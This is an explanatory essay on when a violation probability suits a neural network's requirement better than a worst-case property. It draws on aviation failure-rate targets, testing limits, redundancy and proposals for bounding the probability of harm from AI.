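Even a full distribution of critical radii doesn't determine how often random noise causes failures. In the running example, the input (0.9, 0.9) has a critical radius of 0.05 under the maximum norm. If both coordinates vary uniformly by up to 0.1, the network violates its property 12.5% of the time. A network that fails only when both inputs lie between 0.95 and 0.96 has the same critical radius at that point but fails 0.25% of the time under the same noise.

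## When a probability states the intended requirement better than a worst case

Failure rates and worst-case results can rank the same networks differently, so anyone writing a requirement has to decide which matters. That depends mostly on where the inputs come from and how serious a failure would be.

### The case for a probability

When rain, dust or sensor noise disturbs a network's inputs, no attacker is choosing the ones it handles worst. Mangal and colleagues argue that without an attacker, a violation on a very unlikely input may be acceptable, even though it still breaks a worst-case property.

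Webb and colleagues add that most applications tolerate some risk. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never makes a mistake, and a network large enough to do the job is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to sell the car. A SAT verdict or a timeout is little help with that decision, but the manufacturer can compare a failure rate with the other risks of driving. It can also use failure rates to rank candidate networks that all fail the worst-case property.

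In their shorter paper, Mangal and colleagues argue that developers should state correctness as a probability. Their better argument is that people use neural networks for tasks whose correct behaviour nobody can write down in logic. There is no formula for "pedestrian", for example, so the only specification is a set of labelled examples, on which testers can measure the share of correct answers. They also argue that because training involves chance, a trained network is very unlikely to be right on every possible input. This argument is weaker, because the chance element ends with training and a network trained without it would still make mistakes. Narrow properties can also hold without exception, as 328 of the 500 properties of the collision-detection network do.

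Group fairness is the clearest example because the requirement is itself about probabilities, not a stricter requirement relaxed to make checking easier. Demographic parity, measured as the ratio of two groups' approval rates, can miss unfair treatment. A bank could approve the half of one group most likely to repay and a random half of the other, and the ratio would be 1. Detecting this takes a different probability, such as the approval rate among applicants who would repay.

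### Attackers

Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary. The distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are, and their method may miss the ones an attacker would use.

Suppose one perturbation in a million changes a network's answer. An attacker who tries perturbations at random needs a million attempts on average, but one who follows gradients may need 20 steps, and anyone who finds a harmful input can reuse it. The violation probability therefore measures the difficulty of an attack only if the attacker guesses blindly. For example, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

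Zhao links adversarial robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. Many systems need both. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, has to cope with both fog and stickers designed to fool it.

### A billion uses a day

If a network fails on one input in a million and people use it a billion times a day, it fails 1,000 times a day on average. For $n$ independent uses with failure probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

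$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this is already 63% after a million uses.

The sensible response is to set a stricter threshold, not necessarily to require a worst-case property. If a system is used a billion times a day, keeping the expected number of failures to at most one a year requires $p\le2.7\times10^{-12}$. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 1.1 trillion draws without a failure, as many inputs as the users would produce in three years. This target takes three years' worth of inputs at any level of use, because more use lowers the limit on $p$ and raises the number of inputs per year by the same factor.

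Copies of a network also make the same mistakes. An average of 1,000 failures a day could mean roughly 1,000 every day, or 365,000 on the one day a year when an unusual event gives every copy the same kind of input. The violation probability is the same in both cases, but an operator who can handle 1,000 failures a day may be unable to handle 365,000 in one day.

### Controllers and repeated inputs

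A controller runs many times a second, and each input closely resembles the last. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a program that handles 10 inputs a second for 10 hours, or 360,000 inputs. If each input independently had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, 30% of 10-hour flights would include at least one failure, typically a single wrong command lasting a tenth of a second.

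Now suppose failures come in runs of 1,000, because the aircraft takes 100 seconds to leave the region of inputs where the network errs. The failure rate per input is still one in a million, but only about one flight in 2,800 has a failure. On that flight, the network gives wrong commands for 100 seconds, which could cause a crash even though a single wrong command may have no effect.

The chance of at least one failure is at most $np$, or 36% here, however the inputs depend on each other. This holds only if $p$ is the failure probability for the inputs that the controller receives in use. That is hard to ensure, because a wrong command changes the next input and can steer the aircraft into states that nobody sampled. A better requirement limits the probability that a randomly drawn flight ends in a collision, where the whole flight is simulated with the controller's own commands.

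### Failures that an average hides

Suppose a network fails on 10% of inputs from one person in a hundred and never on anyone else's. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, which may look acceptable. A separate limit on each group's failure rate would reveal the problem, though testing a small group takes many more random draws unless testers can sample from it directly.

Someone also has to specify the groups, and twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce about a million combinations. If each group contains only one input, the network either always fails or never fails on that group, so any failure-rate limit below 100% becomes a worst-case property again.

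A plain probability also counts all failures equally, whether they delay a train or derail it. Webb and colleagues suggest that the input distribution could give more weight to damaging violations, but the result would no longer measure how often failures occur. It is clearer to give each failure a severity score and limit the average score. But if a delay scores 1 and a derailment 10,000, a railway could offset one more derailment by preventing 10,000 delays. Conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst outcomes, reduces this problem. Another option is a societal risk curve, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as a limit on how many harmful events of each size may happen per year.

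### The choices behind a perturbation ball

Perturbation balls require somebody to choose their centres, norm and radius, just as a probability requires somebody to choose the input distribution. People often object to probabilities because the result depends heavily on that distribution. But Mangal and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to select the centres of the balls either, so researchers pick them ad hoc, and the result doesn't cover any input outside the balls. The usual norms and radii are mostly conventions that make proofs and comparisons easier.

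These balls leave out many ordinary changes. Moving a black-and-white digit sideways by one pixel changes pixels along its edges from 0 to 1, which puts the image far outside a ball of radius 0.1. Brightening a photograph by 10 steps out of 255 takes it outside the common radius of 8/255, although few people would notice. With a radius of 0.5, however, every ball contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5, so no classifier can be robust around examples of two different digits.

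Worst-case properties also count harmless violations, as φ2 did when ACAS Xu networks repeated the previous advisory.

Some of these criticisms apply only to specifications that use a ball around an input. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole classes of encounters, and the task determines their bounds. Using a probability does not automatically avoid the problems of a ball, because local probabilistic robustness uses the same ball and so still depends on its centre, radius and norm. The advantage of the probabilistic version is that very unlikely violations have little effect on the result.

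A large advantage of a worst-case proof is that it doesn't require knowing the input distribution. If no permitted input violates the property, the violation probability is zero under every distribution on those inputs. When such a proof is computationally feasible, there is little reason to settle for a probability.

### Failure-rate targets in aviation

Experiments on neural networks mostly use round numbers as thresholds, whereas safety engineers base thresholds on the harm that a failure would cause. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) categorizes aircraft system failures by severity, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a probability limit for each category.

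| Category | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ or less |

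The last figure goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for all such causes combined. Checking the total for every aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one $10^{-9}$. The number rests on rough estimates, but the FAA keeps it because aircraft designed under these rules have been acceptably safe in service.

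Aviation certification combines a probability requirement with a worst-case requirement that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. A calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ also doesn't suffice if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For emergency evacuation equipment, where too many factors affect the probability, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

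Engineers must also usually assign a probability of 1 to conditions that the aircraft is designed for, such as landing in very poor visibility, so they can't use the rarity of fog to excuse an unreliable landing system. The equivalent for a neural network would be a separate limit on the violation probability in each such condition, instead of a single limit on the average over all weather.

Zhao recommends measuring failures per hour for systems that run continuously and failures per demand for those that act only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. Zhao also stresses that safety is a property of the whole system. A network with a reliable backup can therefore be allowed a higher violation probability than one without.

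### What testing can demonstrate

The limit for catastrophic failures is far too strict to verify by ordinary testing. Butler and Finelli use a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure takes 114 years on average.

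Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that one can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

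Small networks allow much faster tests because a computer can run them on simulated inputs. At 10 inputs a second, the FAA's limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour corresponds to $2.8\times10^{-14}$ per input, if every wrong output counts as a catastrophic failure. By the 3/n rule, showing that a network meets this limit takes about $1.1\times10^{14}$ draws without a failure. An ACAS Xu network would need about two years on one computer, or 18 hours on 1,000 computers. An ImageNet classifier would need about 10,000 years on one computer.

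For a small network, the main obstacle is getting the input distribution right. If the simulator omits a kind of encounter that accounts for one in a trillion real inputs, and the network always fails on those inputs, the real failure rate is at least 36 times the limit.

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed. If two obstacle detectors each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 100 million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining different sensors or different models for this purpose. Showing the rate for one detector takes about 30,000 random samples without a miss, whereas showing the rate for the pair directly takes about 300 million.

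The saving depends entirely on the detectors failing independently. If the second detector misses 1% of the obstacles that the first one misses, the joint failure rate is one in a million, 100 times higher than if they failed independently. Networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence even for programs written by separate teams, because no feasible experiment can confirm it at such low failure rates. The FAA asks manufacturers to study independence specifically.

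### Bounding the probability of harm from AI

Some AI safety researchers want similar limits for far more general systems. Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can prove that harm never occurs or guarantee an upper bound on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide collectively how much risk is acceptable.

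They consider testing alone too weak, and one of their examples provides weaker evidence than they suggest. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. A car with that rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without an intervention, so the claim has only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is about three per million miles.

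*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that runs before each action. The system considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory $\tau$ has a probability $P(\tau)$ given the data so far, and predicts a probability $h(\tau)$ that the action causes harm. The check finds the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximizes $P(\tau)\,h(\tau)$, and uses $h(\tilde\tau)$ as its bound on the probability of harm.

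Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 20% and 90%. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted probability of harm gives 0.09%, 1.8% and 0.9%. The second theory has the largest product, so its prediction of 20% becomes the bound. With a limit of 5%, the check blocks the action. The weighted average of the three predictions is 2.8%, so a check that used the average would allow the action.

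The proof for independent data is short. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, the choice of $\tilde\tau$ ensures that

$$P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, provided it had a positive probability from the start, so $P(\tau^*)\ge P(\tilde\tau)$ and therefore $h(\tilde\tau)\ge h(\tau^*)$. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough. If the third theory in the example were true, the real risk would be 90% and the bound of 20% would be wrong. Bengio and colleagues add that their bounds hold only with some probability, and that tighter bounds generally hold with lower probability.

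The main criticism is that such guarantees apply to a model and not to the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified its software before the mission, but according to an analysis Dickson cites, software causes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson argues that engineers have estimates of failure rates for physical systems, but no guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort analysing specific threats.

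*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model can be valid without being exact. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature is correct for every temperature below 50, just as a range from bound propagation is correct for every output inside it. The reply adds that a monitor can switch to a safer backup system when observations don't match the model, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which Guaranteed Safe AI makes explicit.

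This answers the objection that the model must be exact, but someone still has to show that the model is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This requires the limit ε to hold at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. To reach 99.9% over 10,000 steps, ε must be about one in ten million, and confirming that by observation takes about 30 million independent steps without an error. A monitor helps with gradual deviations, but the first deviation it detects may already be catastrophic.

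*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares quantitative risk bounds to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024, through a funding programme, to show that frontier AI can work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It has since cancelled an £18 million part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a sharper focus on tools and cybersecurity since May 2026. Proofs about software depend less on a model of the physical world, so the main criticism applies less to them.

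### Matching the specification to the situation

The table lists a suitable form of specification for each situation, together with the assumption that most needs checking.

| Situation | Specification | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, no attacker | Limit on the violation probability in each operating condition | The noise distribution matches real use |
| Attacker | Worst-case property over everything the attacker can change | The permitted set includes all of the attacker's options |
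| Fairness between groups | Ratio of probabilities, or a separate limit for each group | The population and the groups are the relevant ones |
| Repeated control | Limit on the probability of failure over a whole flight or mission | The simulation includes the controller's effect on its own inputs |
| Rare catastrophe | No single error may cause it, plus a limit on the probability of combined failures | The backups fail independently |
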